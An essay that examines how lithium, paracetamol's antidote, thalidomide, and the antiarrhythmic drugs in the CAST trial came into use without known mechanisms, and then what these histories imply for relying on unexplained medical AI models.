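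Behavioral studies in mice fit the idea that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3 fairly well. Mice with only one working copy of the gene for GSK3β, one of the enzyme's two forms, behave as if they were on lithium, and mice that make extra GSK3β in the brain respond less to the drug. Several GSK-3 inhibitors with quite different structures also mimic lithium. Similar evidence made the case for the GABA-A receptor in anesthesia, but those experiments could directly test the effect that matters in surgery, by checking whether a mouse stayed awake after an injection of etomidate. Researchers have no mouse with bipolar disorder, so the lithium results all rest on swimming, running and similar tests.

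Testing the hypothesis properly would require a GSK-3 inhibitor that is safe enough for patients with bipolar disorder, and after more than two decades nobody has one. GSK-3 is present in almost every tissue and acts on dozens of proteins, so blocking it enough to have an effect in the brain is likely to cause side effects elsewhere in the body. Developers mostly aimed their inhibitors at Alzheimer's disease, but one inhibitor, tideglusib, failed to slow mental decline in a mid-stage trial, and AstraZeneca's candidates were too toxic to develop further.

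### Ebselen, the one substitute that reached patients

The inositol hypothesis led to a candidate drug. Researchers at Oxford searched a library of compounds that had already been given safely to people for one that blocks inositol monophosphatase. They found ebselen, an anti-inflammatory that companies had tested for stroke and hearing loss. In mice, ebselen slowed inositol recycling and reduced the hyperactivity caused by amphetamine, and inositol put into the brain reversed these effects. In two placebo-controlled studies with 60 healthy volunteers, it lowered inositol in a part of the brain involved in emotion.

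Sharpley, Williams and colleagues (2020) then tried ebselen in people with mania or its milder form, hypomania. They randomly assigned 68 patients to ebselen or a placebo for three weeks, on top of their usual drugs, and 60 started treatment. The ebselen group ended up 1.7 points better on a 60-point mania scale, with a confidence interval from 5.3 points better to 1.9 points worse. The team had said in advance that a six-point difference would matter to patients, so the trial came close to ruling out a benefit that large, at least when ebselen is added to other drugs.

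Doctors' overall ratings of severity were slightly but significantly better on ebselen. When the researchers left out patients who were also taking valproate, which may affect inositol too, the difference on the mania scale grew to 3.7 points and almost reached significance. But they chose that analysis after seeing which treatment each patient had received, and when a trial has several secondary measures, one is fairly likely to appear to show a benefit by chance. About nine in ten patients were already on antipsychotics, which leaves less room for any added drug to help.

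Later papers have described the trial more favorably than its main result justifies. *Effects of ebselen addition on emotional processing and brain neurochemistry* describes it as evidence of a benefit in mania. The same paper reports that ebselen did not lead depressed patients to interpret emotions more positively, a change that usually accompanies an antidepressant effect. In 2020 Belmaker's own laboratory, working with the Oxford researchers, reported that ebselen failed to reproduce an effect of lithium in animals treated with pilocarpine, a drug that overstimulates the brain. Belmaker thinks this undermines decades of work on inositol. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one negative result with a drug that has several other effects in the body, but together with the trial, the result leaves the hypothesis with little support from patients.

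### Predicting who will respond

About 30 percent of patients do very well on lithium, and the rest respond partly or not at all. Good responses run in families. A test that identified the responders would spare the others months on an ineffective drug, and might also give a clue to the mechanism.

Pickard (2017), in *Genomics of Lithium Action and Response*, describes the main attempts to find genes that influence how patients respond to lithium. A study of 264 patients of Han Chinese descent linked response to variants in a gene called *GADL1*. The link was statistically so strong that the variants should have worked as a clinical test, but most other groups could not reproduce it, and the gene seems to be barely active in the brain. In 2016 an international consortium published a study of 2,563 patients. Only one region of the genome passed the strict threshold that such studies need because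 they test so many variants. That region contains no known protein-coding gene that would explain the result, and nobody knew what the RNA made there does. Belmaker doubts that the region accounts for much of the difference between patients.

Nerve cells grown from patients have been more promising. Researchers can turn a patient's skin or blood cells back into stem cells and then into neurons. In the first such study of lithium, neurons from six people with bipolar disorder fired more readily than neurons from four healthy people. Lithium calmed the cells of the three patients who had done well on it, but not those of the other three. Even if the drug's effect on cells were unrelated to its effect on patients, this match would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers studying a second group of the same size found that responders' and nonresponders' neurons become overactive through different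 changes in their sodium and potassium channels, and used these differences to predict response.

Growing neurons from every patient would be slow and expensive, and Belmaker wrote at the end of 2025 that doctors still have no laboratory test for response to lithium. If this work does lead to one, the test might not require knowing how lithium works, since the researchers sorted the cells by their electrical behavior without knowing what lithium binds to.

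### Belmaker's verdict and the replies to it

Belmaker has less reason than most to criticize the field, since his own laboratory spent decades on two of the leading theories. In 1990 he cowrote an editorial weighing the inositol hypothesis against the hypothesis that lithium blocks production of cyclic AMP, a signaling molecule. He now says neither has led to a new treatment or an accepted explanation, and the same is true of the GSK-3 theory and the others.

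He also noticed that lithium always turned out to affect whatever was fashionable to study. In the 1960s and 1970s, when psychiatrists studied noradrenaline, they found that lithium changed how the brain handled it. Researchers then found that lithium affected dopamine receptors, the signaling systems inside cells, the control of genes, and proteins that keep neurons alive. Perhaps lithium does all of this, because it works at concentrations thousands of times higher than those of most psychiatric drugs and can interfere with many magnesium-dependent processes at once. Or perhaps researchers found what their equipment let them look for. Bipolar disorder may also be several illnesses, which lithium helps in different ways.

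Psychiatrists and drug companies found the alternatives to lithium without knowing how lithium works. In the early 1970s a Japanese psychiatrist found that the epilepsy drug carbamazepine helps in bipolar disorder. Belmaker spoke with him but couldn't establish why he had tried it. A German psychiatrist tried valproate, another epilepsy drug, after reading that it was sedating. Companies tested newer antipsychotics in mania because the older ones worked, then found, to many doctors' surprise, that the newer drugs also prevent later episodes. In the BALANCE trial, 41 percent of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, against 31 percent on valproate. Belmaker thinks that difference is too small to outweigh side effects when choosing a drug for a particular patient, and would rather money went to comparing treatments than to more biochemistry.

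There is a respectable case that lithium works by inhibiting the enzyme GSK-3. Snitow and colleagues point out that lithium directly inhibits few enzymes, which leaves few candidate targets. Besides the usual tests of a drug's target, they require that other inhibitors of the target have the same effect as lithium and that restoring the target's activity reverse that effect. In mice, GSK-3 passes most of these tests. Nobody has developed a new psychiatric drug that targets GSK-3, but this is weak evidence against it, since the inhibitors that reached patients failed in a different disease or proved toxic. Valproate, several antidepressants and some antipsychotics also inhibit GSK-3, though indirectly, which would give these unrelated drugs something in common.

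Campbell, Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Insulin signaling as a therapeutic mechanism of lithium in bipolar disorder*, suggest that the two main hypotheses describe one system. Insulin makes cells convert PIP2 into a related molecule, which activates an enzyme that switches off GSK-3. Lithium slows the supply of PIP2, which should weaken the insulin signal, but it also inhibits GSK-3, which should imitate the signal. Diabetes is also more common in people with bipolar disorder, which makes the idea worth testing. Campbell and colleagues think lithium's opposing effects may help to explain how one drug can steady a system that swings both ways, but a theory in which lithium can either strengthen or weaken the signal will be hard to disprove.

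Belmaker is right so far, since no patient with bipolar disorder takes a drug that came from research on how lithium works. The evidence is weaker for his further claim that one more study won't fill the gap. Nobody has yet tested the GSK-3 hypothesis in patients with bipolar disorder, and studies of patients' own neurons are recent and small.

### Lithium and the kidneys

Up to half of patients on lithium become thirsty and pass large amounts of dilute urine, in some cases several liters a day. Researchers can explain this side effect fairly well. In the last stretch of the kidney's tubules, called the collecting duct, cells take up sodium through channels that also let lithium in. The lithium causes the cells to make fewer aquaporins, the pores through which water normally returns to the body, so more water leaves as urine. Pickard lists several competing accounts of how lithium reduces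 aquaporins once it is in the cell, including ones involving GSK-3 and inositol, but doctors could act knowing only how lithium gets in.

Amiloride, an old diuretic, blocks those sodium channels. Diuretics usually increase urine output, but if amiloride kept lithium out of the cells, the cells should recover their pores and patients should urinate less. In 1985 Daniel Batlle and colleagues gave it to nine patients on long-term lithium, and their urine volume fell by about a third. A small placebo-controlled trial later found that it also helped patients concentrate their urine.

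This is the clearest case in lithium's history of a gain that depended on an explanation, but the gain is modest. Doctors had known since the 1950s that another family of diuretics, the thiazides, reduces urine in similar conditions, though thiazides also raise the level of lithium in the blood, which increases the risk of poisoning. Lowering the dose of lithium often helps too. Kidney damage is a more serious problem than excess urination. By Pickard's figures, lithium eventually causes visible, lasting damage to the kidneys in about 1 percent of patients, and Belmaker reports that dialysis and transplants have become a real issue among people who have taken it for decades. Nobody has shown that amiloride prevents this damage, and doctors rely on regular blood tests to catch it early.

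### Lithium and Alzheimer's disease

The GSK-3 hypothesis also suggested that lithium, which was already in use, might slow Alzheimer's disease by inhibiting GSK-3. In Alzheimer's, a protein called amyloid forms plaques between brain cells, and another, tau, forms tangles inside them. GSK-3 attaches phosphates to tau, which encourages tangles, and seems to promote the production of amyloid.

In August 2025 Bruce Yankner's group at Harvard claimed in *Nature* that the brain needs traces of lithium and that Alzheimer's may begin when lithium runs short. NIH's *Lithium levels tied to Alzheimer’s disease and dementia* (2025) summarizes the work. The group measured 27 metals in brain tissue from people who had died with normal memory, mild cognitive impairment (a noticeable decline that often comes before dementia) or Alzheimer's disease. Lithium was the only metal that was clearly lower in people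 with mild impairment. It was concentrated in amyloid plaques, which suggested that amyloid traps it.

The group then fed mice a low-lithium diet, which halved the amount of lithium in the cortex, according to *Pandora’s Box* (2025). On this diet, mice bred to develop Alzheimer's-like disease had more plaques and tangles and worse memory. The researchers then compared 16 lithium salts and chose lithium orotate, which is less attracted to amyloid than the usual carbonate. Small amounts of orotate in the drinking water reduced plaques and tangles and restored the animals' memory, while carbonate did little. Dutchen's *Could Lithium Explain — and Treat — Alzheimer’s Disease?* puts the effective dose at a thousandth of the psychiatric one.

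Belmaker objects to that dose. A concentration of 0.001 millimolar would block about 0.1 percent of GSK-3, so any effect of such traces of lithium can hardly come from inhibiting that enzyme directly. He also objects to the special role of orotate, since any lithium salt that dissolves in the stomach releases the same lithium ions.

Both points are good chemistry, but they count more against the proposed explanation than against the group's results. The mice on a low-lithium diet did worse whether or not GSK-3 was the reason, and traces of other elements, such as iodine, are essential to the body. The difference between the two salts is harder to accept. Either some of the orotate reaches the brain intact or something else differed between the groups, and other laboratories will have to repeat the experiment to find out. Yankner warns against relying on mice and tells people not to take lithium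 on their own. In September 2025 his group was planning a trial of orotate in people.

Trials of ordinary lithium have so far given little encouragement. *Low-Dose Lithium for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Gildengers, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-year trial of lithium carbonate against placebo in 80 people over 60. Those who finished on lithium were taking 195 milligrams a day on average, and had a blood level of 0.17, well below the psychiatric range. None of the six main outcomes met the researchers' preset threshold. The closest was word recall, where scores fell by 0.73 points a year on lithium and 1.42 on placebo. The differences in word recall and in shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were larger among people with amyloid in their brains, but only 21 such people entered the trial. The researchers also planned to measure GSK-3 activity, but the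 assays failed, so the trial couldn't show whether lithium was acting on this enzyme, which was the reason for trying the treatment.

Two analyses of the combined evidence reached opposite conclusions within months of each other in 2026. *Lithium and long-term cognitive outcomes in bipolar disorder and early dementia*, a systematic review, found slower decline on low doses in trials that lasted a year or more. Dolan (2026), in *Lithium supplementation does not slow cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease, meta-analysis finds*, reports on a pooled analysis that found no benefit in either Alzheimer's disease or mild impairment. The favorable review included only four trials of these conditions, and their doses differed more than a hundredfold. They had 290 patients in total, so few that adding or removing one small trial can change the result. None of the trials in that review was long enough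 or large enough to settle whether lithium delays dementia. That will require a large trial in patients already confirmed to have amyloid.

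## How often does knowing a mechanism help, and when does it mislead?

Aspirin, the general anesthetics, metformin and lithium are a biased sample. All four worked well enough to stay in use for generations, so an explanation had less room to improve them than it would a mediocre drug. The sample also leaves out treatments that began with an explanation and then failed. Nobody has counted how often explaining an old drug led to something useful, but researchers have measured whether new drugs are more likely to succeed when there is good evidence that their targets matter in the disease.

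### Drugs with genetic support

Most drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in patients. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* notes that every drug entering human trials has already worked in some model of the disease, such as a sick mouse, yet 51 percent of mid-stage trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal.

Human genetics can provide better evidence. Some people are born with a variant that makes a particular protein more or less active. If they get a disease unusually often or rarely, the protein probably helps cause it, and a drug that acts on the protein is more likely to work.

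Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested this on 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, taken from a commercial database of drug programs begun since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 known links between a gene and a disease or trait. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the gene for the target to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3 percent. The main result was a ratio:

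relative success = share of supported pairs that succeed / share of unsupported pairs that succeed.

Drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene, probably in part because researchers then know which gene is responsible, while for common diseases they often know only the stretch of DNA. About one in ten drug programs that reach human trials ends in approval, so a ratio of 2.6 implies a success rate of roughly 23 percent with genetic support and 9 percent without it.

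Researchers found most of the genetic links after the drug programs had begun. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, since companies can't have pushed the supported drugs harder because of evidence they didn't have. But it also means the ratio measures the advantage of having picked a target that matters, which companies mostly chose for reasons other than genetic evidence. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that single-gene evidence also predicted later successes.

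Linking a gene to a disease still leaves much to do before there is a drug. Before 2020, large surveys of the genome had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Leaving aside genes that also had evidence from single-gene disorders, only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug.

These results are most useful to a company choosing what to work on, because at that stage nobody knows whether the drug will help patients. With an old drug, that is already known. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that genetic surveys later pointed to the targets of statins and some older diabetes drugs, but this only confirmed that the targets were good ones. Minikel and colleagues also found less genetic support for targets such as COX-2 and the main opioid receptor, whose drugs are used for many unrelated conditions, often to relieve symptoms. The ratio of 2.6 is therefore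 a poor guide to the value of learning how a painkiller or an anesthetic works.

### Paracetamol and its antidote

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) came into use in 1955, and doctors reported the first poisoning in 1966, according to *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury*. An overdose can destroy the liver over several days, though the patient may feel fairly well at first.

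In 1973 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health used animal experiments to work out why paracetamol can damage the liver. In animals first given phenobarbital, which speeds up the breakdown of drugs in the liver, paracetamol disappeared from the tissues sooner but did much more damage. When the researchers slowed the breakdown with another chemical, paracetamol stayed longer and the liver was largely protected. So the poison had to be something the liver made from paracetamol. It attached to liver proteins only once the liver had run out of glutathione, a small molecule that neutralizes reactive chemicals.

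*Antidotes in Clinical Toxicology* describes how an acetaminophen overdose uses up the liver's glutathione. The liver gets rid of most of a normal dose by attaching glucuronic acid or sulfate to it. Enzymes convert some of the rest into NAPQI, a toxic substance that glutathione neutralizes. In an overdose, the liver can't attach glucuronic acid and sulfate fast enough, so more of the drug becomes NAPQI and the glutathione runs out.

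This suggested treating patients by helping the liver make more glutathione. Mitchell, Thorgeirsson and colleagues (1974), in *Acetaminophen‐induced hepatic injury*, argued for trying this in people. British doctors first used cysteamine, which protected the liver but made patients very sick. They then turned to N-acetylcysteine, which doctors had given since the early 1960s to thin the mucus of people with cystic fibrosis (*N-Acetylcysteine*). The body turns it into cysteine, an ingredient of glutathione. In 1979 Laurie Prescott's group in Edinburgh reported that 1 of 62 patients treated within ten hours had severe liver damage, compared with 33 of 57 earlier patients who had received no antidote.

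Trial and error probably wouldn't have found this treatment so soon, because without the glutathione experiments, a doctor would have had no reason to give a mucus thinner to somebody with liver poisoning. Finding the antidote didn't require knowing how paracetamol relieves pain, which researchers were still debating in 2025, according to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*.

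The explanation also misled doctors for a while. If the antidote works only by replacing glutathione, it should be useless once NAPQI has done its damage, so doctors often withheld it from patients who arrived more than about 15 hours after an overdose. A randomized trial published in 1991 tested it in 50 patients whose livers were already failing. Twelve of the 25 who received it survived, compared with 5 of the 25 who didn't. The trial was small, but doctors now treat late patients too. The drug may help them in some other way, perhaps by improving oxygen supply to their tissues.

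### Thalidomide and cereblon

Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, with more than 10,000 cases in at least 46 countries, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause by noticing how many of the mothers had taken it. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in late 1961, before anyone knew how it harmed embryos.

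Thalidomide returned to use mostly through luck. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and the patient's painful skin inflammation cleared up. In the late 1990s doctors in Arkansas tried it on 84 people with advanced multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, on the theory that it would stop tumors from growing blood vessels. About a third improved. Chemists had meanwhile made stronger relatives of the drug, and one of them, lenalidomide, won US approval in 2005. Doctors had thalidomide's main modern uses, and an improved version, before anyone knew its target.

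In 2010 Hiroshi Handa's group in Tokyo identified thalidomide's target, a little-known protein called cereblon, by attaching the drug to tiny beads, mixing them with the contents of cells, and seeing which protein stuck. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* describes the key test, in which the group gave zebrafish and chicken embryos a version of cereblon that thalidomide can't bind, and the drug no longer harmed them.

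Cereblon helps cells tag unwanted proteins for destruction. Researchers at first thought that thalidomide simply stopped it from doing this, but later work showed that the drug makes cereblon tag proteins it would normally leave alone. Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, explain that the related drugs lenalidomide and pomalidomide make cells destroy two proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos, which stops myeloma cells from multiplying.

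Thalidomide also makes cells destroy several proteins that a developing limb needs, including SALL4. People born with a faulty gene for SALL4 can look so much like thalidomide survivors that doctors have confused the two conditions, but nobody has shown that the loss of SALL4 accounts for all of thalidomide's damage. Rodent cereblon differs slightly from ours, which helps explain why the drug deforms the limbs of humans and rabbits but not those of rodents.

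The largest gain was a new way to design drugs. Most drugs block a protein, but thalidomide showed that a small molecule can make a cell destroy one. Chemists now build molecules with one end that binds cereblon, as thalidomide does, and another that binds a protein involved in a disease, so that the cell destroys the second protein. A trial published in 2025 compared one such drug, vepdegestrant, with a standard hormone treatment in 624 people with advanced breast cancer. Among patients whose tumors had a mutated estrogen receptor, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 5.0 months on vepdegestrant and 2.1 on the standard drug. Across all patients, the difference was not statistically significant. Thalidomide's chemistry gave the designers of these drugs a ready-made way to bind cereblon, though other work on protein destruction might eventually have led to them too.

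The 2010 discovery of how thalidomide works has done less to prevent birth defects. Doctors still rely on contraception and pregnancy tests, and children with thalidomide injuries are still born in countries where patients take the drug for leprosy. Chemists can now check whether a new drug related to thalidomide destroys the protein SALL4, but finding that it doesn't wouldn't prove the drug is safe in pregnancy, because the loss of several other proteins may also cause birth defects.

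### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s many doctors reasoned that suppressing these extra beats with drugs would save lives. Flecainide and encainide, which slow electrical signals in the heart by blocking sodium channels, suppressed them very well.

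The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Investigators first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did in 1,727, and only they entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on these drugs, 56 had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

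The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A second phase tested the third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

The drugs reduced the extra beats, as doctors wanted, but the beats turned out to be a bad guide to survival. Frequent extra beats may mostly be a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them leaves the damage untouched. The drugs also caused harm directly. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that when flecainide slows signals in muscle that is short of blood, a signal can travel in a loop and keep re-exciting the heart, which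 can cause a fatal rhythm. The investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths when they reported the full results in 1991.

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the result surprised the trial's own safety board. Perhaps not everyone should have been surprised, because a systematic review in 1983 had found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths (Testing Treatments, *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*). The earlier trials had mostly measured heart rhythm and were too small to detect a change in deaths.

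Estimates of the total harm differ widely. Testing Treatments cites tens of thousands of American deaths a year at the peak of the drugs' use. Maloney reports that more than 200,000 people were taking flecainide or encainide when the trial's result came out. If they had all been as vulnerable as the trial's patients, the two drugs would have caused about 12,000 extra deaths a year, but many were taking them for heart rhythm problems other than those studied in the trial.

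*Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) found no sign of the deaths in national statistics. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no temporary rise while the drugs were popular. The study's statistical model ruled out an excess of 6,000 or more deaths a year. But the study also found that total sales of such drugs hadn't grown, so the new ones were mostly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were dangerous too, the switch would have caused no rise in deaths, and the statistics can't show how many people the whole group killed.

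### Do doctors need to know that a mechanism exists?

Philosophers of medicine have argued about cases like these since 2007, when Russo and Williamson's *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* proposed that causal claims in those sciences rest on two kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, which a trial can provide. The other is evidence that some mechanism connects the two.

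Illari (2016) explains how evidence of a mechanism and comparisons of outcomes each make up for a weakness in the other. Two things may go together only because a third causes both, and finding a mechanism that links them makes this less likely. But only a comparison of outcomes can reveal when a real mechanism has no net effect, or a harmful one, because another mechanism works against it. In CAST, for example, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients through another mechanism.

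In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) replies that good trials are often enough. Doctors accepted aspirin for pain and general anesthesia without knowing how either worked. Howick also thinks that reasoning from mechanisms fails more often than philosophers admit, because the body is so complicated that no one can be sure they have found every relevant pathway. One survey listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

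Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, replies that the thesis does not require doctors to know the details of a mechanism. They need only good reason to believe that one exists, and trials can provide that reason. If several large, careful trials agree and researchers can rule out chance, bias and other explanations, then some mechanism must connect the drug to the recovery.

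This defends the thesis against the counterexamples of aspirin and lithium, but also weakens it. If a convincing trial also counts as evidence of a mechanism, requiring two kinds of evidence adds little in ordinary cases. Howick objects that the argument is circular, and that anyone who makes it concedes that trials can be enough.

Williamson's best reply is that sometimes we have good reason to think no mechanism could exist. In a trial published in 2001, somebody prayed for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 hospital patients, four to ten years after their illness. The patients in that half had had slightly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson says even a well-conducted trial can't establish such an effect, because nothing known to science lets a prayer change the past. Howick would also reject the result, but mainly because the trial was weak by ordinary standards. Deaths were no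 lower in the prayed-for group, the differences in fevers and hospital stays were tiny, and the author may have picked them from many measurements. Both reasons are good, though Howick's would no longer apply if somebody repeated the trial perfectly and got the same result.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for Russo and Williamson, because doctors seemed to have both kinds of evidence. Women who took estrogen after menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't, and researchers had a plausible mechanism involving blood fats and blood vessels. A large randomized trial reported in 2002 that the treatment didn't protect the heart and probably harmed older women. Williamson could say that the earlier studies never properly established that estrogen made a difference, because the women who chose it were different to begin with. Howick points out a sign of this in the data,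 which is that women who took hormones were also less likely to be murdered. That defense is fair, but it means that the plausible mechanism gave false reassurance, much as one did with metformin and cancer.

The paracetamol antidote fits Williamson's view better. Doctors adopted it for early treatment without a randomized trial because its mechanism was well tested and patients who received it did much better than past patients. Howick could accept this case too, because he allows that reasoning from a mechanism can be enough when it has no serious gaps. His example is using radiation to shrink a goiter that presses on the windpipe, which he thinks should obviously help the patient breathe.

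Unlike CAST and the COX-2 inhibitors, the antidote and goiter cases involved few steps between treatment and outcome, and researchers had checked most of them. Before CAST, researchers had assumed the most important step, that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, without checking it.

Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers decide whether a result applies to people who weren't in the trial, which trials can't easily do. Williamson gives the example of limonene, a substance in citrus peel that causes kidney tumors in male rats through a protein that only they have, so the tumors are little evidence of a risk to people. Thalidomide posed the opposite danger, because normal limbs in rodents were little evidence that human babies would be safe. Nobody could have explained that difference before researchers found cereblon, nearly fifty years after the drug was withdrawn. Howick and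 Aronson raise the general problem that researchers may have to learn how people respond before they can tell whether animals respond the same way.

Flecainide's mechanism suggests that more people could take it safely, but the evidence from patients is mixed. Since CAST, doctors have avoided the drug in most kinds of heart disease, though they still prescribe it for irregular rhythms in people with otherwise healthy hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that this restriction is too broad. Most of CAST's patients had joined within a month of a heart attack, and if the drug kills by slowing signals in muscle that is short of blood, it may be safe for people whose coronary disease is mild and stable. In one series of 348 patients who took flecainide for at least a year, ten-year survival was similar whether or not they had coronary disease. In a larger study, though, patients with blocked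 arteries did much worse on flecainide or a similar drug than on sotalol, another heart rhythm drug. Doctors chose the treatment in both studies, so they may have given flecainide to their healthier patients, and Karakasis and colleagues want proper trials before anyone relaxes the restriction.

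## What do these drugs show about relying on unexplained AI?

Howick's argument that good trials can be enough closely resembles one in the debate about medical AI. Some models can detect eye disease in a photograph of the retina or estimate a patient's risk of dying, but neither the doctor nor the model's designers can explain a particular answer. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed to aspirin and lithium to argue that regulators should not make such explanations a general requirement.

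### The case for testing instead of explaining

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the relevant physics well enough to justify a bridge's design by calculating its loads and stresses. Doctors can rarely justify a treatment this way. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century, and lithium for half a century, because patients got better on them.

London thinks such results are often sounder than the theories meant to explain them, and acting on some of those theories harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because more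 of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the control group.

London would have regulators treat a model much as they treat a drug, approving it for the tasks it was tested on and discouraging other uses. Before hospitals adopted it, a trial would compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

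London also thinks a readable model can mislead. In one case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and they did well there. London says the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data. They would probably have missed it if they had only measured accuracy.

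### Replies to London

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque models altogether. But they object that accuracy doesn't guarantee benefit to patients. A model might diagnose better than doctors do and still help nobody if doctors ignore or misread its answers. In one study they cite, some pathologists only wanted a tool to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves, and didn't much mind if it was inaccurate. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than an opaque one.

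That is possible, and the CAST trial showed how badly an intermediate measure can mislead. But only a trial can show whether the more readable model helps patients more, and London asks for trials. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that tools for explaining an opaque model after the fact only approximate what the model does. If such a tool highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis learns little about whether it is correct. A rule requiring explanations might produce many of this kind.

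Another philosopher argues that prescribing lithium differs from relying on an opaque model. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it steadies mood, but does know why this patient is getting it. The patient has an unstable mood, and a known share of trial participants of similar age and background improved. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. On this view, doctors should use such a model only if they can confirm its advice independently, as a writer checks a suggested spelling, or if the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

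A trial of the model would remove much of this difference. If researchers randomly assigned patients to care with or without the model's advice, a doctor would know who took part and how they fared, just as with lithium. The average result could still hide a group for whom the advice is bad. Lithium's average also hides a lot, since many patients get little from the drug. But every patient on lithium in a trial gets the same drug, while a model may advise each patient differently and recommend treatments that nobody has tested for that illness.

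### What exactly lacks an explanation?

People in this debate want explanations of different things. A doctor may want to know why a model flagged one particular patient. A regulator may want to know how the whole model works to judge where it will fail. A developer who has fine-tuned a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may want to know why the fine-tuning worked.

London and his critics discuss individual answers and whole models, but these drugs are more like fine-tuning and other interventions on a model. Doctors add lithium to a body that nobody designed and compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A model that reads scans is more like a laboratory test or a colleague's opinion. The histories of these drugs are therefore fairly direct evidence about whether explaining an intervention is useful, but much less direct evidence about whether a doctor should trust an unexplained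 diagnosis.

Explaining one of these things also doesn't explain the others. Researchers might learn which part of a scan led to a diagnosis without learning why an extra round of training made the model more accurate. They might also learn how an intervention on a model works without understanding much else about the model, much as doctors know how amiloride keeps lithium out of kidney cells but not how lithium affects mood.

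### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries more than London does about answers without explanations. He says we take on "intellectual debt" when we use something without knowing why it works. Doing so can be sensible, and he thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. But he is concerned that machine learning lets people take on this debt in many fields at once, without keeping track of it.

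Zittrain dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, the year of Loll's crystal structure. The second date is late, since Vane and Majerus had explained the main steps by the mid-1970s. By 1995, researchers had used their findings to test very small doses for the heart and had begun developing selective painkillers. Aspirin's mechanism was explained in stages, and the early stages brought most of the practical gains.

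One danger of relying on an unexplained system is that it may fail on inputs nobody thought to test. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole. They also painted a plastic turtle so that the classifier labeled it a rifle from every angle. Researchers have used the same kind of manipulation to fool models that classify skin lesions. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed these failures.

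Zittrain also draws a comparison with drug interactions. A thousand drugs can form 499,500 pairs, far too many to test in patients, so doctors discover many bad combinations only after people have been harmed. Knowing the drugs' mechanisms would shorten the list. If the thousand drugs fell into 50 groups, each made up of drugs that act alike, there would be 1,275 combinations of groups to consider, counting pairs within a group. The groups would be imperfect, but doctors could check the most likely problems first.

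His example from software is less convincing. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using simple programs to price the same used biology textbook. Each day one set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other then set its own at 127.059 percent of the first's. Together these rules raised the prices by about 27 percent a day, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in about six weeks. The lower price was roughly that high when a biologist noticed. But both programs were easy to explain. The prices rose because nobody had considered the two programs together, and explaining each one separately would not have prevented it.

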